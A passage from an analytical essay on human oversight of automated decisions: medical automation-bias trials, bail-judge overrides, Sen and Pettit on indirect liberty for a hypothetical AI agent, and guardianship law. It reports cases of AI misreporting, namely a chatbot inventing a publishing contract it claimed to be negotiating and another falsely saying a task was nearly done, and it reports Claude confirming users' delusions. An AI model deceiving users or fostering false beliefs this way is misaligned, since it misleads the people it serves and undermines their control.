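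At that speed, the doctors together spent about 100 hours on the 300,000 denials. Cigna's target for a different kind of review, the advance approval of expensive treatment, was four minutes per case, according to a later report on the website of PNHP, an American doctors' campaign group. Some of the doctors considered this too short. At four minutes each, the PxDx denials would have taken 20,000 hours. The doctors may have agreed with Cigna's list, but they could not have judged whether a particular patient needed the test.

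One of the patients, a physician named Nick van Terheyden, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read his medical record and found the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid. So human judgement could change the result, but only for patients who kept appealing. Cigna expected about 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial.

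Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, that its doctors do not reject claims without examining them, and that nobody loses care, because the review takes place after treatment. The Hospitalist reports that two Cigna health plan members sued the company in California, alleging that it had failed to give their claims the thorough, fair and objective review that state rules require. Cigna called the lawsuit highly questionable.

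### Green's survey of oversight policies

Green (2021) argued in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that the fault in cases like these lies in the idea of requiring human oversight, rather than in its execution. He collected 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them laws or bills, and sorted them into three groups. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes entirely alone. Others require that a person be free to depart from the algorithm. The most demanding require "meaningful" oversight, but none of them defines the term.

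Green found little evidence that any of these approaches works. An agency can get around a ban on fully automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Freedom to depart from the algorithm does not help much if people cannot tell when it is wrong. London police checking a facial recognition system's matches judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges have frequently overruled risk scores, but often to detain people the algorithm would have released, and more often when the defendant was Black. The documents that call for meaningful oversight rely on explanations and on telling reviewers to weigh all the evidence. Green cites experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations, and others in which people relied too heavily on automated advice even after training.

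He concluded that oversight rules can do harm because they make a bad algorithm look safe and shift the blame from the agency that chose it to the official who used it. He thinks an agency should improve or stop using a system that needs frequent correction. He proposed that agencies justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

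Green judges human review by whether it improves decisions, not by whether reviewers can change them. The American judges clearly had jurisdiction, and he objects to how they used it. The London police may also have had it but rarely used it. Among these examples, only Cigna's doctors plainly lacked the means to judge individual cases. More time might have helped the doctors but not the judges.

### Doctors with wrong advice

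Green wrote before professionals began using language models in their work. Most of the recent trials of how they use these models are in medicine, where researchers can usually establish a right answer. There is much less evidence about lawyers and public officials.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated advice and overlook information that contradicts it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output. Half could consult unaltered ChatGPT-4o recommendations, while the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six cases. Using the advice was optional, and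 NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants in both groups used it.

Physicians given the unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Half of the second group's cases contained no planted error, so this average probably understates the harm from flawed advice. If wrong advice affected only the cases it concerned, scores on those cases fell by about 28 percentage points. The physicians had time and full authority to decide, so a lack of either cannot explain the fall.

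Earlier experiments found larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. It is unusual for so many wrong suggestions to follow a perfect start, so the results may not apply to a working clinic.

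Clinicians may follow advice they do not much trust. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, most of them nurses, reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in correct ones, yet accepted half of the wrong ones. Reviewers' reported trust in a system is therefore a poor measure of whether they defer to it.

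### Judging first, explanations, training and warnings

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. The physicians each answered 16 questions alone, then saw answers and sources from an AI system called CORA, judged whether the sources supported its answers, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

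The physicians abandoned their first answer in 127 of 219 disagreements with CORA (58%), and the change was usually an improvement. In 171 of these disagreements, the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right, and the physician switched to CORA's answer in 110. In the other 48, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and the physician gave up the correct answer in 17.

All the physicians judged first, so the study cannot show whether doing so made them more resistant to bad advice. When CORA was wrong and they thought that none of its sources supported its advice, they kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions, compared with only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one source did. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign perceived support at random. Physicians who were already unsure may have been more inclined to find a source convincing.

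Even so, the result fits other research on explanations. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer more when an answer is harder to check independently. An explanation may therefore help when it makes checking easier, for example by pointing to the guideline sentence that settles the question. It is more likely to mislead when it only makes the answer sound better supported.

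Physicians in the Pakistani trial still showed automation bias after 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained group, so it does not show whether training reduced that bias. The physicians also had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, more than 600 times as long as Cigna's doctors spent, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. None of these trials varied the time allowed, so they cannot show how much a rushed reviewer would gain from a few more minutes.

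*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* found that warning physicians about particular AI recommendations improved their diagnostic reasoning. In the study, 72 physicians with AI training evaluated six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers planted errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light accuracy rating for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, although the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 1.4 to 13.9.

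The researchers derived the traffic light from the average rating of three other language models. The physicians who benefited may have examined doubtful cases more closely or simply deferred to the light. Either would raise their scores, but only closer examination would mean they were using their own judgement more. The light would also fail to warn them of any mistake that all three models shared.

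### Good advice that doctors left out

Studies have found both automation bias and its opposite. In the scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 10 of 57 studies described over-reliance or related biases, while others found that clinicians dismissed alerts or trusted a system too little.

For *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) recruited 101 American generalist physicians and asked each to write treatment plans for six real cases in which a doctor had sought a specialist's advice. Each physician did two cases with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Access to AI improved the plans, but the physicians exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with the model when they used it, and often left out good recommendations it had made. They scored lower than many AI systems working alone. Wu and colleagues calculate that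 if the physicians had added those recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' or the model's.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that showed the same pattern. Fifty physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with a language model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians working without it. The physicians kept control over the diagnosis, but their patients might have done better if they had exercised that control less.

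Reviewers are also sometimes right to ignore AI advice. Wu and colleagues found that following a system's recommendations directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of these severe errors were omissions, such as failing to suggest a test. A reviewer who reads only the system's recommendations is unlikely to notice these omissions.

Evidence from working clinics is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without help from a chatbot. A classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets, and diagnoses, tests and treatments did not differ significantly. This is good evidence that the physicians did not copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but weaker evidence that they weighed them critically, since the notes would look much the same if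 the physicians had ignored the chatbot or would have written similar things anyway.

Technical faults can show whether professionals notice wrong advice in real cases. Chouldechova (2022) used a fault at a child-maltreatment hotline, where software had shown some incorrect risk scores to the call workers who decide which reports to investigate. After the hotline adopted the tool, workers' decisions moved closer to its assessments. Deference alone could explain that shift, so the important comparison is whether workers reject incorrect scores more often than correct ones. Green, who is generally sceptical, cites an evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a child-welfare system in Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of its errors. Hotline workers hear the caller and can look up a family's history, so they may know things that the score leaves out.

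### Bail judges who override often

Many American bail judges see an algorithm's prediction of risk when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial, and in some courts they also see a recommendation. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of lenient bail increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the predictions stayed the same, so the judges were not responding to new information about risk. Albright suggests that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging for judges by reducing their liability. A judge who releases someone on the system's advice can point to that advice if the person commits a crime.

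Giving judges better explanations or more time would do little to reduce this form of deference, because they may already understand the case well. Changing how courts respond to mistakes might reduce it more.

Judges can also override recommendations often and make matters worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers about 60 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges had the authority to override the algorithm for any reason, and they did so in 18% of cases. They overrode about 12% of its recommendations to release and more than half of its recommendations to detain.

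To test whether overrides helped, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, which separates her skill from her willingness to take risks. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of the 80 miss a court date or are arrested again. The algorithm could also have released 80, starting with those it rated lowest-risk. If only 14 of its 80 would have missed court or been rearrested, the judge's overrides reduced accuracy. If more than 16 would have, her overrides increased it.

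A judge who follows the algorithm's ranking but releases more people than it recommends has a difference of zero. She changes what happens to many defendants without predicting any worse. Her overrides reflect her view of how much risk the public should bear to keep people out of jail.

Nobody knows how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random among people arrested at the same time and place, so lenient judges released some defendants very like those whom strict judges detained. Angelova and colleagues used these differences between judges to estimate misconduct among the people whom the algorithm would have released but a judge detained.

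They found that the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 24 extra cases for every 1,000 people released. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm and made fairer decisions. These judges overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so no one could have identified them from their override rates.

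The better judges seem to have used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing about a serious violent arrest in someone else's case. The two groups did not differ in experience or politics, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

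Automating release decisions would probably have reduced misconduct, but the city would have lost the benefit of judges who outperformed the algorithm. It could instead restrict discretion to judges with a good record, or teach the others to consider the same factors as the better ones. Either would require the city to regularly repeat Angelova and colleagues' comparison of each judge with the algorithm.

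Their comparison is possible because the law in this city, unusually, gives bail judges a single aim, to release most people while keeping misconduct low, so an override can be called a mistake. Judges who sentence offenders may balance several aims, such as punishment, rehabilitation and public safety. A judge who departs from a risk score might be predicting badly, or might think that a parent of young children should stay out of prison despite the risk. The offender's later record could be used to check the prediction, but not to decide whether the sentence was right.

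## If an AI chooses as you would, have you decided?

Bail judges decide what happens to other people, whereas a personal AI agent would decide for its own user. She could assess the agent by how often it chose what she would have chosen.

Suppose a town council gives every resident an AI agent. Marta's agent books her appointments, replies to the clinic, orders her food and votes for her in local referendums. In its first year it makes 400 choices, all of them the same as she would have made. The game-form account of rights describes the actions open to each person, and on that account Marta did nothing that could count as deciding. Sen's account requires only that the outcome follow her preference, so she may have decided all 400.

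### Indirect liberty

Sen thought that other people could serve a person's liberty by acting as she would have chosen. The philosopher Philip Pettit discusses two of Sen's examples in *Capability and Freedom* (2001). In one, doctors withhold a treatment from an unconscious patient because she would have refused it, even though they think this lowers her chances of recovery. In the other, police officers prevent street crime, so people who don't want to be mugged get what they want, although the police exercise the control. Sen concluded, "To see liberty exclusively in terms of who is exercising control is inadequate".

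In *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) distinguishes how much freedom a person has from how much that freedom adds to her well-being. This distinction answers a cruder defence of Marta's agent, that she got what she wanted and nothing else matters. Sen pointed out that standard economic theory values a shopper's range of options only by the one she picks, so by that standard she would be no worse off if everything else on the shelves vanished. Suppose the agent predicts that Marta will choose the operation, and the clinic therefore stops offering physiotherapy. She still gets her operation, but she has less freedom, whether or not the loss harms her.

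How much the loss matters depends partly on why freedom is valuable. Sen contrasted the economist Milton Friedman, who defended free choice mainly because it is so productive, with his fellow economist James Buchanan, who gave liberties priority for reasons other than their results. If Friedman's reason were the only one, Marta would have no complaint about an agent that chose as well as she did with less effort.

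### Getting your way by luck or by favour

Pettit agrees with Sen that a person can be free without making the choice herself, but only if her preference controls the result. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients with hips like Marta's prefer surgery, and an agent books surgery for all 1,000. The bookings match what 900 patients want, but no patient's preference affected the result.

A person's preference has to decide the outcome whichever option she prefers. Otherwise, Pettit argues, people could free themselves by changing what they want, and a prisoner who came to like prison would be there freely.

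Pettit adds a requirement Sen had not stated, that a person's preference must take effect without depending on anybody's favour. He imagines an oil-rich ruler who spends his income on his poor subjects, perhaps on a whim. They get plentiful food, excellent teachers and flights to the best foreign hospitals, and may decline any of it. Their preferences are decisive, but only as long as the ruler pleases. If that were enough for freedom, subjects whom the ruler disliked could become free by flattering him. The police in Sen's example are different, because Pettit assumes that citizens could force them to change their ways if they stopped doing what citizens want.

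The philosopher G. A. Cohen, whose criticism of Sen prompted Pettit's article, thought people have access to whatever they actually have, however they came to have it. The ruler's subjects do have the hospitals, and Pettit accepts that they are much better off than before. A sick subject may also care more about whether the ruler will pay for her flight than whether he could refuse, but even a very reliable forecast that he will pay gives her no means of making him do so.

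### An agent that Marta cannot dismiss

Marta might have either of two agents. She can dismiss the first whenever she likes and hire another or do without. The council has assigned her the second permanently, and its supplier can change the settings. Both agents make the same 400 choices, and each would have made any of those choices differently if she had preferred something else.

Both agents serve her indirect liberty in Sen's sense, but only the first meets Pettit's extra requirement. She could replace the first if it began to put the clinic's costs ahead of her wishes, but with the second she could only hope that the council or the supplier would correct it. She depends on their favour because they control what the software does.

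The supplier could lock the settings, so that nobody could ever make the second agent do anything except follow Marta's preferences. But she might get tired of this and want to choose her own food. An agent that followed all her preferences would then stop ordering for her, which amounts to letting her dismiss it. An agent she cannot dismiss therefore has to ignore at least one preference she might have, the preference for deciding herself. On that matter it fails even the requirement that Sen and Pettit share.

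Marta's right to dismiss her agent is useful only if she can bear the consequences of using it. If the clinic accepts bookings only from agents, she would lose her treatment by dismissing hers. Pettit accepts that independence from favour comes in degrees, depending on how hard it is for others to impose their will.

### When handing over a choice is delegation

A person who never interferes with her agent may still control it. Pettit calls this virtual control. The arrangement runs without her, but she would review and change it if the results stopped matching her preferences. His later chapter *Freedom in the Spirit of Sen* treats the distinction between active and virtual control as independent of the one between direct and indirect freedom.

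Virtual control explains how delegation differs from a loss of jurisdiction. Marta can correct a bad arrangement only if she knows that the agent is choosing for her, can check what it chose, can take the decision back, and has the skill to make a better one.

A patient may not know that her clinic uses automatic replies, since it could switch them on for everyone and mention it on page nine of a notice. In Pettit's account, a person goes along with an arrangement because it gives her what she prefers, and she can't do that if she has never heard of it.

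Marta can check the agent's choices without reading them all. If the agent got 20 of its 400 choices wrong, she would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one mistake by checking 20 at random. She should write down her own choice before she looks at the agent's, or she might endorse one she would not have made, as most participants did in the Lund experiments with faces.

Marta cannot undo an operation, so the agent would need to ask her before committing her to one. It could safely order the groceries without asking first, since she could return them.

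The skill Marta needs is often modest. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, do not consider someone disempowered if they can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. Marta has to recognise when a plan doesn't suit her and know how to find another adviser, but she doesn't have to be able to plan an operation herself. Without those skills, dismissing one agent would only make her dependent on the next.

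People hold human experts to similar conditions. Few patients could check a surgeon's work, but they can usually ask a second surgeon, and surgeons answer to courts and professional bodies. Marta could rely on an independent auditor in much the same way, provided the auditor did not use the same supplier's software.

### Agents that vote and bargain

Voting through agents makes checking harder, because each resident sees only her own vote. Suppose 5,200 residents want to reopen the library and 4,800 do not, and the agents cast 95% of the votes correctly. If the error rate is the same on both sides, 260 yes votes turn into no votes and 240 no votes turn into yes votes, and the proposal still passes with 5,180 votes. But if all the agents share a fault that turns 500 yes votes into no votes, it fails with 4,700. The agents are 95% accurate in both cases. A resident who found that her agent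 had voted wrongly might think it was just bad luck. The town would therefore need a collective check, such as asking a random sample of residents to vote for themselves and comparing the results.

Some difficulties would remain even if an agent were perfectly accurate. Marta might oppose the library until she hears a neighbour speak about it at a public meeting. Her agent could vote according to the view she holds now or the view it predicts she would hold after the meeting. If every resident stays at home and leaves the matter to an agent, no meeting takes place and nobody's mind is changed by one. Pettit also notes that a person may prefer one thing when the matter affects only her and another when she knows what other people want. An agent that had learned from Marta's shopping could therefore misjudge how she would vote.

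In bargaining, what a person would accept is a poor guide to what she would have obtained. Suppose Marta would sell her piano for €300 rather than keep it, and her agent agrees to €310. The agent correctly predicted that she would accept the offer, but she might have held out and got €400.

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, recounts a case in which an AI only appeared to negotiate. A security guard in Guangdong, who wrote poems between twelve-hour shifts, spent months discussing them with a chatbot. It told him that it was negotiating a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance and 30% royalties, and named a place in his town where he would meet an agent and sign. The meeting never happened, because the chatbot had invented the contract. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou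 to ask for an explanation. The guard knew he had delegated the negotiation and could have stopped at any time, but his information about it came from the chatbot.

### When advice changes what people want

An agent that both advises Marta and acts for her may change the preferences it is supposed to follow. Suppose its predictions are right 80% of the time in January and 95% in December. It may have learned more about Marta, or she may have come to want what it recommends, and the accuracy figures would be the same either way.

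Some changes of this kind are welcome. If Marta learns that the operation fails more often than she had thought, and decides against it, she has a better reason for her new preference than she had for the old one. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, offer a way to distinguish harmful influence from the ordinary kind. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that:

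- her beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
- her value judgements are not true to her own values;
- her actions do not fit those values.

Their example is a man deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could convince him that the forest, which is full of endangered species, is degraded scrubland. It could pressure him into putting economic needs above wildlife when he doesn't really rank them that way. Or it could draft his public comment and misstate his position.

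### What 1.5 million conversations contained

Sharma and colleagues looked for these effects in 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out conversations with almost no bearing on the question, such as purely technical work, and a second rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three counts. Because transcripts rarely reveal a person's real values, the ratings mainly measure potential, which is whether the conversation was the kind that could disempower the user. Confirming a user's delusion about a government plot counts as severe potential for distorted beliefs. The potential is severe for values when the user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI, and for actions when the user hands over many decisions in different areas of life.

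The severe rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study. The last column also covers conversations with moderate potential, so it is not a subset of the severe cases.

| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | About 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | About 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | About 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

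The signs included users who ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of theories Claude had confirmed. Other users sent messages Claude had written and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort users' beliefs.

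Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, followed by society and culture and by health and wellness, at about 5% each. A chart in Anthropic's summary shows somewhat higher rates of about 9.5%, 6.2% and 5.6%. The rate was below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use. In one common pattern, users asked what to say at every step of a romance, and Claude wrote whole messages for them, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them.

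Users seemed to like such conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated interactions, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Approval was below average when users showed signs of having made judgements or taken actions that did not fit their values. It was still above average when users had adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they still believed them. Marta's satisfaction with her agent would therefore be weak evidence that it was serving her well.

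Companies often train AI systems with a preference model, which scores answers according to what people tend to prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented conversations designed to draw out disempowering answers. Picking the highest-scoring answer from up to 32 candidates did not much change how often the chosen answer was disempowering.

In the rated sample, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the subjects where it was already most frequent. Sharma and colleagues could not establish why. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

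The study could overstate or understate harm. Someone who asks for a draft may send it because it says what they mean, yet the conversation could still count as potentially harmful. Other users may regret a message without telling Claude, and the researchers could not follow users across conversations. The results also cover only Claude, and other assistants may behave differently or attract different users.

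The severity ratings are rough too. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so the model could still have often confused moderate with severe. Anthropic's chart shows moderate potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 245 conversations. If the model had wrongly rated one in ten moderate cases as severe, more than half of the severe ratings would be mistakes.

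These users kept jurisdiction over their own messages and relationships when they used Claude. They could have ignored a draft or written their own, and Anthropic stresses that they usually asked for what they got and seldom objected. But those who sent Claude's draft unchanged, without considering whether it was what they wanted to say, gave up authorship. Sharma and colleagues do not treat deference as disempowering in itself, since a person can follow advice and still act on her own values.

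Their definition largely leaves out how much a person can decide. They accept that even a prisoner can be empowered within his situation. Raz's man in the pit would count as empowered because he knows exactly where he is and scratches his ear whenever he wants to. Every resident of a town that had lost control of its budget could also count as empowered.

### Feeling more capable

Interviews with daily chatbot users give a more favourable picture. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. Participants kept video diaries of their AI use, and researchers then interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work. Participants most often reported feeling more able to shape their own lives. They described gains in completing tasks, thinking clearly,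 managing emotions, dealing with other people and, less often, handling institutions. An AI adviser can also make people better at checking other experts, as when one parent in Singapore learned enough about autism from a chatbot to test the expertise of their son's clinicians.

Mistakes did little to deter participants. Rhonda, an American business owner, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It kept telling her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to do it herself. She continued to use it, partly because she credited it with helping her escape a religious cult. That may have been sensible, but participants weighed errors against perceived benefits, which they could have misjudged. Being able to check an agent protects people only if they are willing to act on what they find.

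Another American participant, Angela, credited her chatbot with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. Sharma and colleagues classify it as a pattern with severe potential when users end relationships because Claude has called a partner "toxic" or "manipulative". The same conversation could fit both descriptions. Neither Angela's own account nor a transcript would be enough to tell whether the chatbot helped her see her situation clearly or steered her away from a relationship she valued. That depends on what her partner was like and what she cared about.

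Many participants also feared becoming dependent on AI. Travis, who used it for data analysis, caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and told himself to do it in his head. People who doubted their own judgement often deferred more to AI. One of them, Lila, got stuck repeatedly revising work emails because she believed whatever ChatGPT wrote must be better than her own version.

People with unpredictable lives and little support tended to use chatbots for more things, and reported the largest gains. Those with secure lives and plenty of friends mostly kept to narrow tasks. If this pattern holds generally, a guaranteed income might make the town's residents less inclined to hand over their decisions. But the sample was small and made up of keen users, and Google, which sells a chatbot, paid for the research.

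People who felt personally confident rarely felt they had influence over society. Elsa, a German actor and writer, said of AI's effects, "I can't stop it". An agent could make every resident feel more capable at home without giving the town any more control over its budget.

### Choices without a preference to follow

Ji argues that people can appear to make the most important choices of their lives without really making them. Ji builds on the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's account of "opting", in which a person faces an irreversible choice that will change who she is and means giving up another life she might have led. She can also enter a new life by converting, when outside pressure changes what she values, or by drifting, when small steps commit her before she notices. Ji worries that AI systems can preserve the appearance of opting while people in fact convert or drift. In one example,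 a student picks computer science because AI makes it look like a valuable career, while the same technology is automating the simpler programming that junior staff used to do.

Parents, teachers and careers advisers have always made some futures look more sensible than others. Ji accepts this, but argues that AI compresses a slow process, producing a confident plan before a person has had time to try things, fail and change her mind. Ji supports this claim with philosophical argument and examples rather than measurements. Testing it would mean following students for years and comparing how they reached their decisions, because how happy a student is in her career doesn't show how carefully she chose it.

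Ji would require AI systems to disclose what prediction cannot settle and to allow for users who could not easily recover from a mistake. Institutions would have to keep records of the assumptions behind their recommendations and offer people a second chance when a recommendation fails.

Choices like these also set a limit on indirect liberty. Sen's doctors could follow the unconscious patient's preference because she already had one. Ji cites the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences change what people value, so people cannot fully judge those experiences in advance. Suppose Marta is considering leaving the town to live near her daughter. Her choice may depend on whom she talks to and what she tries first. If her agent predicts that she will go and gives up her flat, it has not followed her preference, because she was still forming one. Marta can't foresee her life there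 any better than the agent can, but she could stay with her daughter for a month before deciding.

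## Have people kept rights and security while others decided for them?

No AI system has yet run a town like Marta's, but courts, colonial powers and national governments have often decided for other people while promising to protect and provide for them. The closest match would be a group that kept its rights and livelihood and lost only the power to make its own decisions. Citizens of oil-rich states and aristocrats who had lost political power had the livelihood, but their histories are mainly evidence about whether it lasts.

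### Adults under guardianship

In adult guardianship, a court finds that a person can't manage some or all of her affairs, usually because of dementia, an intellectual disability or mental illness, and appoints someone to manage them. A plenary guardian decides nearly everything, including where she lives, what treatment she gets and how her money is spent. A partial guardian decides only the matters the court lists. Guardians have traditionally had to act in the person's best interests, under the court's supervision.

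This arrangement is formally much like the town's. The person keeps her property and her claim to care, and only her legal powers pass to someone else. But she may then have no way to enforce the claims she has left. In 2002 a council official acting as guardian to Rusi Stanev, a Bulgarian man diagnosed with schizophrenia, sent him to a care home in a remote mountain village without ever having met him. The buildings were dilapidated, the food and heating were poor, and Stanev could not leave without permission. He also could not ask a court himself to restore his legal capacity. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights found that Bulgaria had violated his rights to liberty and to a court hearing, and had subjected him to degrading treatment.

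Stanev lacked material security and the legal standing to bring the claim he most needed to bring, so his case cannot show how a person is affected by losing only the power to decide. People under guardianship can also lose their money. In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office described 20 cases in which guardians had stolen or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people. The office chose those cases because they involved abuse, so they cannot be used to estimate how common it is, and many guardians are relatives who do the job well without pay.

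Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the General Assembly adopted in 2006, gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Legal capacity means both holding rights and being able to exercise them. A country that perfectly housed and fed everyone under guardianship would still fall short of Article 12, because those people would keep their claims to care but lose the power to make their own legal decisions.

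The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, in *General comment No. 1* (2014), defined the substitute decision-making that it wants states to abolish. Any one of three features is enough:

- the law removes a person's legal capacity, even for a single decision;
- someone else can appoint the substitute, possibly against the person's will;
- the substitute follows what seems to be the person's objective best interests instead of her own will and preferences.

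The committee added that an impairment must never be a ground for denying legal capacity, partly for reasons of equal treatment. A man with an intellectual disability who lends his savings to an unreliable cousin may lose control of all his money, while a man with no diagnosis who does the same keeps his bank account.

The committee wants supported decision-making instead. Suppose a man with an intellectual disability inherits €20,000. A guardian would decide what to do with it. With supported decision-making, a supporter he had chosen would explain what a savings account is and what might happen if he lent the money to his cousin. The man would then decide, and the bank would have to carry out his decision even if the supporter thought it foolish.

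Spain rewrote its law along these lines in 2021, abolishing plenary guardianship for adults and court declarations that an adult is legally incapable. A court can still appoint a curator, who normally assists the person and may act in her place only in exceptional cases. When acting in her place, the curator must try to decide as she would have, taking account of her life history, beliefs and values. This is close to Sen's indirect liberty and has the same weakness, since the person depends on someone else to understand her preferences correctly.

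It is hard to say how much difference such reforms make to people's lives. In American surveys of people who use disability services, those without a guardian are more likely to have a paid job, but courts tend to appoint guardians for people with more severe disabilities, who would find work harder to get anyway. The legal scholar Nina Kohn and two colleagues reviewed the research on supported decision-making in 2013 and found very little evidence about how it worked in practice. They also warned that supporters could steer the people they were helping, with less supervision than guardians have.

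Most countries have not gone as far as Spain. Finland is a better comparison with the town than Bulgaria because it has a generous welfare state. In 2025 the committee expressed concern about the large numbers of disabled people under guardianship there, in findings compiled by the International Disability Alliance (2025). The committee objected to guardianship itself, whether or not the care was good.

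### When somebody else has to decide

One objection is that some people can't decide, however much help they have. An unconscious patient can't, and someone in a psychotic episode may refuse all food because he believes it is poisoned. When Canada and Australia ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, they declared that they understood it to allow others to decide for a person in some circumstances.

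The committee says that when nobody can establish what a person wants, even after a serious effort, others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences. This standard works for an unconscious woman who spent years telling her family what she thought about life support. It gives little guidance for a man who has never been able to communicate a preference, or a woman who gives away her savings in a manic episode after guarding them for thirty years. In her case, present will and settled preferences conflict, and someone has to choose which to follow.

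Spain's Supreme Court faced this problem within days of the new law taking effect. A man with a hoarding disorder had filled his home with rubbish and refused all help. The court ordered support that included cleaning the home, reasoning that the disorder prevented him from seeing that he needed help. It is hard to say that this decision followed his will, although the court said it served the purpose of the law.

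The objection shows that somebody must decide for some people some of the time. It does not easily apply to the town, where the council handed over decisions because the systems were better at them, and no court found the residents incapable. Marta can weigh surgery against physiotherapy, even if the clinic's system weighs them better. That is not reason enough to appoint a guardian for her, because anyone who knows a better decision-maker could then be given one.

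### Governing in trust

Colonial governments claimed to act as guardians of whole peoples. John Stuart Mill, who worked for the East India Company, defended despotism over societies he thought unready for freedom. The UN Charter of 1945 described the well-being of people in colonies as a "sacred trust".

Belgium gave people in the Congo some material security but little legal standing. The colony came closer than most to providing the welfare that colonial rule promised, and by the 1950s it had one of the widest networks of primary schools and clinics in tropical Africa. But Congolese people had no vote before the local elections of 1957, the law treated them differently from Europeans, and the state made farmers grow cotton and other crops. Belgium also trained almost nobody to take over. The colony's first university opened in 1954, and there were fewer than thirty Congolese graduates at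 independence in June 1960.

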